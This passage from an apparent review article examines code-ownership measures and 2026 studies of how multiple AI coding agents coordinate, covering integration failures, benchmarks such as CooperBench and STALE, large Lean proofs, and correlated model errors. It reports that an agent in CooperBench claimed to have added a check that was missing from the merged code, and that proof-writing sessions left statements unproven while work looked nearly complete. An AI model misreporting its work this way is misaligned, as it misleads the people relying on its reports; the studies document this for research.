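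There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Before training, the researchers removed measures that were closely correlated with others, which may have excluded some of the main alternatives to ownership. The commit-based share may also have predicted defects partly by showing whether anyone had changed the file at all. Unchanged files have no commit-based owner, and typically only 2% of them had a defect after release. A model that identified these files would classify many files correctly without using any information about how developers divide their work. Finally, an importance score has no direction, so the ranking doesn't show that a higher share goes with fewer defects.

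### Counting reviewers

An ordinary version history shows who wrote each change but not who reviewed it. Many projects require a review before a change is merged, and a senior developer may review most of the changes to a module while writing very few. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues included reviewers when calculating ownership. They studied six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt (a toolkit for building applications) and OpenStack (a cloud computing platform). They used only modules where every change had been reviewed, so that unreviewed code would not distort the results.

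The researchers gave each developer D two shares of each module M. The authoring share is the usual one, a(D, M)/C(M), where D wrote a(D, M) of the C(M) changes to M. For the reviewing share, each change k is worth one point, which its R(k) reviewers split equally. The reviewing share is the sum of 1/R(k) over the changes to M that D reviewed, divided by C(M). The researchers also tried splitting each point by the number of comments each reviewer made, and got similar results. In both roles, a share above 5% counts as major.

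Suppose a module had 40 changes. Maria wrote one of them and reviewed 12 others, each with one colleague. Her authoring share is 1/40, or 2.5%, so she is a minor author. Each shared review counts as half, so her reviewing share is 6/40, or 15%, which makes her a major reviewer. The usual measures count only authoring, so they would rate her as barely familiar with the module despite her reviews.

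Many minor authors were also major reviewers, 41% to 58% of them in Qt and 13% to 22% in OpenStack. Between 67% and 86% of the people who contributed to a module reviewed changes to it without writing any, so the usual measures leave them out. Of these review-only contributors, 18% to 50% were on the projects' own lists of core developers.

Modules with defects after release tended to have a larger proportion of people who were minor as both authors and reviewers, while clean modules tended to have a larger proportion of minor authors who were major reviewers. In a model that adjusted for module length, churn and how widely changes were spread across the module's files, the proportion of people who were minor in both roles still had a significant relationship with defects in five of the six releases, and it was the most important measure in three. In four releases, the probability of a defect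 rose quickly once more than half of the people involved were minor in both roles.

Thongtanunam and colleagues conclude that a module with many minor authors should not count as risky if those people have reviewed many of its changes. They want teams to look harder at changes from people who have written little of the module and reviewed few of its changes.

An important weakness of the study is that it adjusted for size and churn but could not separate the effect of inexperience from the effect of having many contributors. As with minor contributors in Windows, the proportion of people with small shares rises almost automatically with the number of people. The two were so closely correlated that the researchers left the total number of contributors out of the model. If a module with 60 inexperienced contributors has more defects, the cause may be their inexperience or their number.

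The data also don't show why reviewing might help. Reviewers may catch bugs, or they may be people who know the code and write better changes to it. Anyone who left a comment, even a trivial one, counted as a reviewer.

### What both camps could accept

Bird's team and their critics agree that a fair comparison must at least account for module size, but they disagree about how much the number of people matters after that. In Windows, the number of people added a lot to the prediction of pre-release failures, at Brightsquid it usually added a little, and in the telephone switch it added nothing detectable. Neither side has shown that taking people off a module would reduce its defects.

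They could also agree on a simpler measure, the total number of contributors. Outside Windows, it does about as well as the number of minor contributors, and it needs no threshold. An auditor who uses it should compare files with similar lengths and numbers of changes, because otherwise it will mostly pick out long files that change often.

The two camps already give nearly the same advice about review. Bird's team, Rahman and Devanbu, and Thongtanunam's team all recommend extra scrutiny for changes by people with little experience of the code. The evidence from Qt and OpenStack indicates that people can also gain experience by reviewing code, so someone who has written little of it is not necessarily a newcomer.

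Anyone can also measure code length and count changes without knowing who made them, so both remain usable as warning signs when a Git log lists ten agent sessions as one person.

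## The view that agents fail where their work must fit together

The studies of human teams provide little direct evidence that poor communication causes defects, but agents are easier to experiment on. A researcher can give two tasks to a single agent, give the same tasks to a pair, and run the same tests on the results. Several groups did this in 2026, and most found that the pair did worse.

Proponents of this view argue that agent teams have the same coordination problem as human teams, but worse, because agents work fast and a session gets information about other sessions' decisions only if someone passes it on. Muku (2026) points out in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* that agents work in seconds, so the conflicting code often already exists when a warning about another agent's change arrives. On this view, the risk lies at the interfaces between pieces of work, even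 though each piece can look fine on its own.

These experiments measure only how much worse agents do when they divide the work. None of them gave the same tasks to pairs of human programmers, so they can't show that agents coordinate worse than people do.

### How an integration failure happens

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example in which two agents change a program that looks up prices.

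1. Both agents start from the same code, which reads and writes prices directly in a database.
2. Agent A makes lookups faster by keeping a copy of each price in memory, called a cache. It also changes the existing update function so that updating a price deletes the cached copy.
3. Agent B, which can't see A's work, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing them to the database. This is correct for the code that B started from.
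4. Git merges the two changes without a conflict, because they affect different lines.
5. Someone looks up an item that costs 100, and the program caches the price. B's function then changes the price in the database to 80. The next lookup finds the cached copy and returns 100.

Both agents wrote code that was correct at the time. Agent A introduced a rule that every price update must clear the cache, and agent B broke it with no way of knowing it existed. The program keeps running but returns a wrong number.

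Tests can easily miss this bug because it appears only if someone looks up a price both before and after a bulk update. Both agents' tests could pass even on the merged code. The bug would also be hard to detect with the methods in the ownership studies. If A and B had worked in separate files, each file could have had one contributor and an ownership share of 100%. The obvious repair only adds code that clears the cache, so an SZZ tool would have no old line to trace.

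Other integration failures are much easier to notice. In another example from Xia and colleagues, one change renames phone2numeric, a function in the web framework Django that turns letters in a phone number into digits. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes a new function that calls it by its old name. The merged program stops with an error as soon as anyone uses the new function, so even a simple test would expose the fault.

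### One agent or two

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, March 2026) tested whether better instructions prevent such failures. Each of the 51 tasks asked for a Python class, a group of functions that share data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote half of its functions without communicating. The two agents had to store the shared data in the same way. If one agent keeps records in a list and the other expects a dictionary, which looks up records by key, their halves won't work together.

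The specifications had four levels of detail, from full descriptions with examples down to bare function signatures. With full descriptions, a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent passed 89% of the tests and a pair passed 58%. With bare signatures, the figures were 56% and 25%. The gap stayed between 25 and 39 percentage points across all four levels, and with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Detailed specifications helped the pair and the single agent about equally.

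The experiment made disagreement likely. Chacón Sartori told one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries. The pair also couldn't see the code that sets up the shared data, while the single agent could. In a follow-up experiment, coordination accounted for 16 to 20 points of the gap and the hidden code for 11 to 15. Chacón Sartori concludes that the gap comes from working independently and is not an artifact of the planted preferences. But the follow-up still gave the pair opposite instructions, so it can't separate the effect of dividing the work from that of the instructions. Two sessions with the same prompt might well disagree less.

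A third agent then tried to combine halves written from bare signatures. It reached 53% when given only the signatures and 89%, as high as a single agent, when given the full specification. But the merging agent may have rewritten the class, in which case one agent was again doing the whole task.

The study also tested an automatic checker that looks for mismatched data types without running the code, which could interest an auditor. A task counted as a failure if the merged class passed fewer than half of its tests. When the agents had only signatures, 97% of the tasks the checker flagged failed, compared with 84% of all tasks at that level. With full descriptions, 44% of the flagged tasks failed, compared with 35% of all tasks. Across all levels, the checker missed 37% of the failures.

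*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) used tasks closer to ordinary work. The researchers wrote features for 12 open-source libraries and combined them into 652 tasks. Each of two agents had one feature to build and its own copy of the code, and the agents could message each other at any time. The researchers chose features that were compatible but involved overlapping code. A pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

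The researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts and sorted them by cause. They classed 42% as failures of expectation, where an agent had clearly described its work but its partner carried on as if that work weren't happening. Another 32% were failures of commitment, where an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other 26% were failures of communication, such as a direct question that got no answer. These percentages are rough because there were only 50 cases.

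Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly improve success. Khatua's team explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use, and the result failed.

### Two people with separate requests

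Two people in a company may each ask an agent for a change without knowing about the other's request. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in November, with Claude Opus 4.8 and six combinations of open-weight models and agent software.

Some tasks had conflicting requirements. For instance, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants the option of descending order. A program can do both, but not if each agent rewrites the same sorting command in its own way. Other tasks had complementary requirements, where the agents had to agree on an interface so that their code would work together. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the final code met both requirements. The figures for open-weight models are averages.

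| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, conflicting | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, conflicting | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| A leader knows both requirements and delegates each one | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
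| In parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| In parallel, with free messaging | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| In parallel, with checkpoints for agreeing on changes | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |

The figures for conflicting requirements are low partly because the study included only tasks in which a correct solution to one requirement could not simply be merged with a correct solution to the other. The comparison between arrangements is more informative, because the tasks were the same in each.

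When the agents worked in turn, they recovered most of what they had lost by working in parallel, and they used about as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write). The second agent could see the first one's code and adapt to it, but when their requirements conflicted, it overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of hand-offs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because the agents mistook those edits for failed attempts at their own task.

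The results with a leader matter most for ordinary agent teams, which usually have one. With Opus 4.8, delegating to subagents lowered scores by only four points on conflicting requirements and nine on complementary ones. The open-weight models lost 13 or 14 points. The large losses came when no agent knew both requirements, which is closer to several colleagues running their own agents than to one person running a team.

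Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they must deal with each other as peers without a clear hierarchy. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested frontier models in four simulated settings where agents shared resources such as a budget. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Most of these tasks did not involve coding, so the results support the general pattern more than any figure for code.

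Mediratta's team also examined every failure of Opus 4.8 working alone or in parallel. When one agent did everything, 92% of failures came from code that didn't meet the requirements. When agents worked in parallel on conflicting requirements, both halves passed their own tests in 58% of the failures. Git reported a conflict in nearly all of those cases, so someone would have noticed. When the parallel work was complementary, 53% of the failures came from code that merged cleanly but then broke because the halves used different names, function arguments or data shapes. Auditors have more reason to worry about these failures, because the version history doesn't show them.

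### What happens with more agents

Khatua and colleagues also tested larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this fall would happen even without coordination problems. If each agent adds a feature, as in the rest of their benchmark, a larger group has more features that can fail. If each feature independently succeeds 83% of the time, two will both succeed in about 69% of cases, three in 57% and four in 47%. The measured rates for three and four agents are lower, so larger groups do seem to have had extra trouble, but with so few tasks the size of the effect is uncertain.

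Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, includes a simulation in which up to 32 agents rewrite the same file at once, with a script making edits designed to collide. The first edit merges and each later one conflicts with it, so the number of conflicts is always one less than the number of agents, or 31 for 32 agents. Conflicts therefore grow more slowly than the number of pairs who might need to talk in Brooks's argument, which would be 496 for 32 agents. This result follows from the set-up and is not evidence about how real agents behave.

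Muku's experiments with real agents tested what information they need. One agent changed an invoice's amount from dollars to cents and renamed the field, while another wrote code that added up invoices. Without coordination, Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 15 attempts because the second agent used the old field. It also failed all 15 attempts when given only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. When the second agent received the exact change in advance, as part of a plan that also fixed the order of merging, all 15 attempts succeeded. With the plan, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. The plan gave both earlier notice and more precise information, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. It also tested Muku's own coordination tool on a task Muku designed.

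Agents can also lack this information when they work one after another. In another of Muku's tests, a project contained two interchangeable login modules. The team had decided to use only one, but nothing in the code recorded the decision. New sessions always chose the wrong module unless they could read a note from an earlier session, in which case they always chose the right one. Like the successors that Nagappan's team worried about, every new session takes over code without knowing the reasons behind it.

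### Testing changes alone and together

An agent's code may fail a test because the agent made a mistake or because its work doesn't fit with somebody else's. Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE, published in September, to tell these apart. They run the same set of tests on change A alone, on change B alone and on the two combined. If F(A), F(B) and F(AB) are the sets of tests that fail in these three runs, the amount of interference is

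|F(AB) \ (F(A) ∪ F(B))|,

the number of tests that fail on the combined code but pass with either change alone. If test 7 fails with A alone, and tests 7, 12 and 30 fail on the combination, the interference count is two. Test 7 doesn't count, because A broke it without any help from B. The count measures failing tests and not defects, since one fault can break several tests.

Every run must use the same tests. At first the researchers ran only A's tests on A and only B's tests on B, but ran both sets on the combination. If B's change alone broke one of A's tests, the failure first appeared in the combined run and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. When the researchers corrected these two problems, nearly all the interference they had seen in real projects disappeared.

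The simplest of the three kinds of task gave an agent four small functions to call, while a script changed some of them in a separate copy of the code. When the script renamed functions or added a required argument, the number of failures equaled the number of functions changed. A short message describing the changes reduced the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

The second kind used 417 pairs of real pull requests from Django, where both requests in a pair had changed at least one file in common. An agent wrote a solution to each request from the same starting code, without seeing the other solution. Combining the solutions caused a new failure in only one of 834 runs, and in a single test. GPT-5.5's solutions did not interfere with each other in any of 72 runs on the most closely connected pairs.

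For the third kind, the researchers wrote three breaking changes to each of 12 existing Django functions. One renamed the function, one added a required argument, and one changed the type of value it returned. GPT-5.5, which did not see the change, wrote new code that called the function. In 105 of 108 runs (97%), the change and the new code each passed alone but failed together.

When GPT-5.5 received a message describing the completed change, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded, including all 36 with a changed return type. The agent had more trouble with required arguments because it sometimes edited the function itself and caused a merge conflict. The researchers generated these messages from the known change, so they were complete and correct, which may be why they helped much more than the messages agents wrote themselves in the studies by Khatua's and Mediratta's teams.

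### Why 97% and one in 834

Every constructed task contained a breaking change and required the agent to call the changed function, so a failure rate near 100% should be expected. The 97% rate shows that this mechanism can cause failures in real code and that a capable model can't avoid them without the missing information. Xia and colleagues state that the figure is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in practice.

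The pairs of pull requests came from work already merged into Django, and Xia and colleagues suggest that development and review had made the changes compatible. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents wrote new solutions that nobody had reviewed. Review could still have shaped the tasks, since each request described a change that had fit with the rest of Django. Programmers on a mature project also avoid breaking functions that others use. In one pair, the first request changed the arguments of a function that the second request's code called, but it only added to what the function accepted, so calls written the old way still worked.

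The selection method also removed some difficult cases. In a typical batch, the researchers discarded 36% of the candidate pairs because the human programmers' own changes had conflicted. A run could count as interference only if both agents had solved their own tasks, and Xia and colleagues don't report how many of the 834 runs met that condition. Their tests came from the original pull requests, so they may not cover what happens when the two changes interact. The price bug, for example, would count as interference only if a test looked up a price both before and after the bulk update.

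Even so, one in 834 is strong evidence against the idea that agents working in parallel usually break each other's code. Interference that the tests can detect seems to be rare for two ordinary requests to a mature project with stable interfaces. The rate could be much higher in a new project, where sessions invent the interfaces as they go. Xia and colleagues say that measuring it would require records of parallel agents' work before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

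Xue and colleagues come closest to providing this. They studied agent teams that built 104 software libraries from written descriptions, and estimated that the teams used 22% of their tokens to redo work because of incompatible decisions at module boundaries. The figure is approximate because a language model sorted the work into categories. It also covers only work on problems the teams noticed, so it doesn't measure how many problems remained in the finished code.

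Their remedy was to make agents record each interface in a form that software can check. The system rejects a module if it finds that the code doesn't match the recorded interface. If an interface changes, agents whose code depends on it can't finish until they have read the new version. These teams passed 28.2% more tests than teams that used ordinary messages, averaged over three benchmarks and several models, including Opus 4.8. They also averaged 10.6% more than a single agent, so dividing the work doesn't have to make the result worse.

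### A thousand agents and one proof

The largest agent teams have written mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher's direction. The proof had 13 million lines, and DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, counted 29,500 intermediate theorems in it.

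Early attempts had failed as this view predicts. According to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of the statements to prove and how they depend on each other. Each statement and its proof had a separate file, so agents rarely needed to edit the same one.

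*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat in November with 1,000 agents running an early version of that model. They had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. Each agent worked on its own Git branch, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted to the main branch. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the original.

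In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced an even longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. About 100 mathematicians wrote the human version, which runs to about 15,000 pages, and the formalization exposed 34 noteworthy problems in it. The agents started from a common plan, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published with the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

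These proofs are correct even though many agents worked on them, so more agents do not always mean more faults. The proofs are protected because a theorem's statement serves as its interface. The statement contains everything an agent may rely on, so an agent can use the theorem in its own work before anyone has proved it. If somebody changes the statement so that it no longer supports a later step, Lean rejects that step. Any assumption that a later step depends on must therefore be written down where the computer can check it, whereas in the price example the rule about clearing the cache existed only in A's code, and nothing forced B to obey it.

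Ordinary Python code rarely has such complete interfaces, so the proofs are weak evidence that 1,000 agents could safely write a data-processing program together. The controlled experiments on ordinary code don't show whether they could either, because they used small teams and none tested Fable 5.2.

Even in Lean, agents can damage each other's work. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in long projects, statements drift from their original meaning and local repairs corrupt distant parts of the proof. Lean can check that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematicians wanted. In the 1,000-agent experiment, the researchers supplied the 60 main statements and their definitions before the agents began.

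## The view that counting agents is not like counting people

Ownership researchers count people because a person who has made few of a module's changes probably doesn't know it well. An auditor who counts sessions as if they were people assumes that a session's share of the changes likewise indicates how much information it had about the module. There are good reasons to doubt this, although dividing work among sessions can clearly cause faults.

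Nobody seems to have published this objection about defects in agent teams. The closest argument is in Wheeler's *The Substrate Collapse* (2026), which is about what human developers know. Managers use measures such as the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. These measures rely on the assumption that whoever wrote a piece of code understands it, which was usually reasonable because writing code forced people to work out what it should do. When an agent writes a module and a person merges it, that person may have studied the code, skimmed it or never opened it, and the version history looks the same in all three cases. Wheeler concludes that authorship is no longer evidence of understanding, and that reweighting commits can't help because the version history doesn't record who understood the code.

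Some evidence suggests that people commit code they haven't read. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports that 33 students read a median of 30% of their agents' code before committing it, and that 15 of them read at most a fifth. Professionals may read more, since these were students and some were short of time.

Wheeler's conclusion is still too strong. Even if people can commit code with any level of understanding, authorship and understanding may still be correlated. People who have merged 50 agent-written changes to a module may well know it better, on average, than people who have merged none. Wheeler has no data on this but proposes a test. If the argument is right, a direct measure of a team's understanding should predict how well it handles new incidents in AI-written systems, while the truck factor should not. Nobody can run the test yet, because no such measure exists for a whole system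 and team.

Even a successful test would not answer the auditor's question. The number of contributors could predict defects for reasons unrelated to knowledge, for instance because it rises with the number of changes.

### One file, counted three ways

Suppose an engineer starts ten sessions to work on a file, and each session starts four sub-agents (further sessions for smaller tasks). Each sub-agent makes one change, so the file has 40 changes. The table uses the usual 5% threshold.

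| Who counts as a contributor | Contributors | Share of each | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's account | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the ten sessions | 10 | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| Each of the 40 sub-agents | 40 | 2.5% | 0 | 40 |

The code is identical in all three rows. By the standards of the Windows study, the file has ideal ownership in the first row and only minor contributors in the last. Even B.dll, the binary with 78 contributors, had at least one who was not minor.

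The count depends partly on how the software divides the work, since one long session could have made the same 40 changes. If sessions contribute equally, the threshold also classes all of them as major contributors when there are 19 and all of them as minor when there are 21. The count can become large without anyone planning it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a case in which one Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt a mathematical problem, and Claude coordinated about sixty sub-agents.

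The right row depends on why contributors matter. If the danger is that nobody is responsible for the code, the engineer is the natural unit. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) notes that agents' terms of service consistently make the human user legally responsible for the code. If the danger is conflicting assumptions, an auditor should count the sessions that worked without access to each other's changes. Ten sessions that worked in turn, each reading the latest version, would count for less than ten that worked in parallel. If the danger is changes made with too little information about the module, the session is the right unit, but its share of the changes is a poor measure of how much information it had.

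The version history often supports only the first count, which can mislead researchers as well as auditors. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study of 508 agent-generated files in which humans authored 83.2% of the commits, and interprets this as a large human contribution. Some of those commits may be agents' work recorded under human names.

Software can't reliably recover the missing information. For *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the lines that identify agents, and trained detectors to find the agents' commits. Given one commit by an agent and one by a human, the best detector gave the agent's commit the higher score 86% of the time, relying mostly on long commit messages and large changes. But only 5.9% of the commits in the test were labelled as agents' work, and the best precision was 33%, so about two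 in three flagged commits were labelled human. The true precision may be higher, because "human" only means that a commit had no recognized agent signature. These detectors also only try to separate agents from people, and don't count sessions.

### What a session knows

People remember at least some of the code they have written, but an agent session has no memory of earlier sessions' work unless somebody has stored notes for it. If yesterday's session made 39 of a file's 40 changes and today's makes the last one, today's session doesn't benefit from the earlier work, even though the same engineer is using the same model.

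An agent that makes only one edit to a module in a session may read the whole module first, so it would have more of the code available while it works than many human minor contributors do. A small share of changes can therefore go with good knowledge of the code. A file with one recorded author may also be the work of ten sessions that had no information about each other.

Reading has limits too. Code rarely records the reasons for a decision, which is why the sessions in Muku's experiment chose the wrong login module until they had a note. A large project also won't fit into one session. Lu, Deng and colleagues met this problem when they used agents to write a long Lean proof in quantum complexity theory. They write in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) that each agent works on only part of the code, and that successive sessions can build the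 same thing twice or represent it in incompatible ways. One person working on the project throughout would be more likely to remember what they had already built.

Experience with the particular file mattered most in Rahman and Devanbu's study, and every new agent session starts without any. No study seems to have tested whether an agent that has just read a file is as risky as a human who is new to it.

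Measuring what an agent had read in its session when it made an edit would be better than measuring the share of changes. The measure would cover how much of the module the agent had read, which of the files that call it, and which notes. Two files edited in ten sessions each could then get very different scores. A company that logs its sessions could check whether these scores predict defects.

### Copies make the same mistakes

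Ten sessions of one model share the same training, unlike ten programmers, who differ in training and habits. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) calls a model that writes code and a reviewing model from the same family "two samples from the same prior", meaning that both start with the same learned tendencies.

People share errors as well. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same missile-defence program independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the screening tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the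 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

Using a different product helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same product failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different products. A majority vote among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million, mostly by outvoting a few very bad programs. The vote couldn't remove a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

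Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared copies of one model with mixtures of different models more directly in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems and measured how much a majority vote improved reliability. Votes among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, compared with 44% for votes among programs from different models. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so giving ten sessions different instructions may not make their errors much more independent. The models were mostly small or old, and the strongest current ones may behave differently.

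Statisticians summarize shared errors with an effective number. If n reviewers judge the same items, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. The formula comes from the variance of an average. With independent errors, averaging n verdicts reduces the variance to 1/n of a single verdict's. With correlated errors it falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is what the smaller number of independent reviewers would achieve. If r is 0, ten reviewers are worth ten, and if r is 1, they are worth one. However many reviewers somebody adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

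Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. On the main task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On a test where each model chose the better of two answers, r was 0.44 and the nine were worth about 2.0 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so simply counting people also overstates their independence, but by less.

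These were different models, and copies may be even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two judges that differed only in their random seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But using different vendors doesn't guarantee independence. Three newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

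A group of models with a low effective number can still judge well. The majority vote of those three models was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than the majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 with an effective number of 3.8.

The formula also doesn't show that ten sessions are equivalent to two programmers, because it applies to reviewers who answer the same question, while the sessions in an agent team usually write different parts of a program. Kohli didn't test code review either. The problem of shared mistakes probably does carry over, since sessions with the same mistaken belief, such as the wrong circle, may each write it into their own files. An auditor who finds such a mistake in one file has a reason to search the others for it, however many authors those files have.

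In a fresh session, a model can catch some of its earlier errors. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to look for vulnerabilities in 89 pieces of code the models had written, all with proven security holes. The models correctly identified 70. The test included no sound code, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

### Agents from different vendors

Shared habits could even be useful where two pieces of code meet. If two sessions must each guess whether to store records in a list or a dictionary, copies of one model should make the same guess more often than different models, so agents from different vendors would write incompatible code more often.

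*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, October 2026) reports data that seem at first to confirm this. The researchers used Git to try merging pairs of agents' pull requests that had been open at the same time in the same project. Conflicts occurred in 48 of 115 pairs from different vendors' agents (41.7%), compared with 119 of 601 pairs from the same agent (19.8%).

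The pairs came from different projects, though, and some projects have more conflicts than others. In the 60 projects that had a pair of each kind, 26 of the cross-vendor pairs (43%) and 17 of the others (28%) conflicted. A gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time by chance (p = 0.078), so the comparison is too weak to confirm a difference. Some agents also conflict often with agents of the same kind. Those rates alone would predict conflicts in 37.4% of the cross-vendor pairs, which leaves only about four percentage points that mixing vendors could explain. The researchers therefore don't claim that mixing vendors causes conflicts. Karthik (2026) had earlier called the raw difference significant in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*.

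The question affects few projects so far, since Karthik found that only 0.5% of simultaneous pairs involved two different agents. The data are also weak evidence on whether copies of a model make similar guesses. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that public records usually name the product but rarely the model, so two products may run the same model. The replay counted only text conflicts, which can happen even when both agents made the same assumptions, and it left out faults like the cached price.

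### Notes and assigned areas

Defenders of ownership measures can reply that a team can give its sessions something like an owner's memory. The team assigns an area of the code to a role, and every session that fills the role reads the notes of earlier sessions and adds its own. If the ten sessions in the example had worked this way, it would be reasonable to count them as one contributor with a share of 100%. Counting by the engineer's account gives the same share, but here the share would reflect knowledge passed from one session to the next.

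The proof by Lu's team shows that such records can support a long project. Sessions shared a map that linked each claim in the original paper to its Lean version, along with a task list, notes on suspected gaps and a history of reviews. The sessions produced 126,367 lines and finished in 63 days. The researchers didn't run the project without these records, so we can't tell how much they helped.

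Their experience also shows that records can mislead. On 29 April, 114 of the 283 target statements were unfinished, partly because some sessions had assumed things they were supposed to prove. The work looked nearly complete because only the main theorem still had an explicit marker for a missing proof. The project recovered after agents had to compare each statement with the paper and record what was still missing. A plain log of earlier edits may even be worse than no log, as it was for the agents that overwrote each other's work in the experiments by Mediratta's team.

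Assigning separate files also prevents fewer conflicts than one might expect. In the replay by Subramanian and colleagues, 79 of the 167 conflicts were between pull requests that had changed no file in common. Their branches had started from different versions of the project, and the merge included those differences. The researchers managed to rebuild 48 of these pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly.

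An agent in a role with notes knows about earlier sessions only what it has read in those notes. Before treating ten sessions as one owner, an auditor would need to see the notes as they stood at each edit, and session logs showing that the agent opened them.

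## Does authorship predict fixes in agent-written code?

If it matters who writes code, some authors' work should need more fixes than others'. In 2026, several groups tested this by tracking agent-written code in public projects after it was merged. One study found that agents' changes needed fixing more often than people's, and another found signs of the opposite. A third showed that the same code can support either conclusion, depending on the measure used.

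None of these studies counted how many agents or sessions had changed a module. They compare agents with people, or one company's agent with another's, so they can't settle the disagreement over ownership. They do show how hard it is to count fixes in agent-written code, and a direct test would also have to count them.

### Fixes within 30 days

*Who Finishes the Job?* compares 6,774 merged pull requests by agents with 5,044 by people in the same popular open-source projects. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Their work dates from December 2024 to July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so the rates may be different today.

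The researchers first looked for candidate fixes, meaning later pull requests that were labeled as fixes, changed at least one of the same files and reached the main code within 30 days. Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate. The researchers then used a language model to judge whether each candidate repaired the earlier change, and checked samples of its judgments by hand. Only 4.5% of the merges had a verified fix, so counting every candidate would have made the rate about five times as high.

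The study compares agents with people only over the months when it has data on both. Then, 3.68% of 2,012 agent merges and 2.34% of 4,063 human merges needed a verified fix, a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Within the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. The interval is wide because only 74 agent merges and 95 human merges had a fix.

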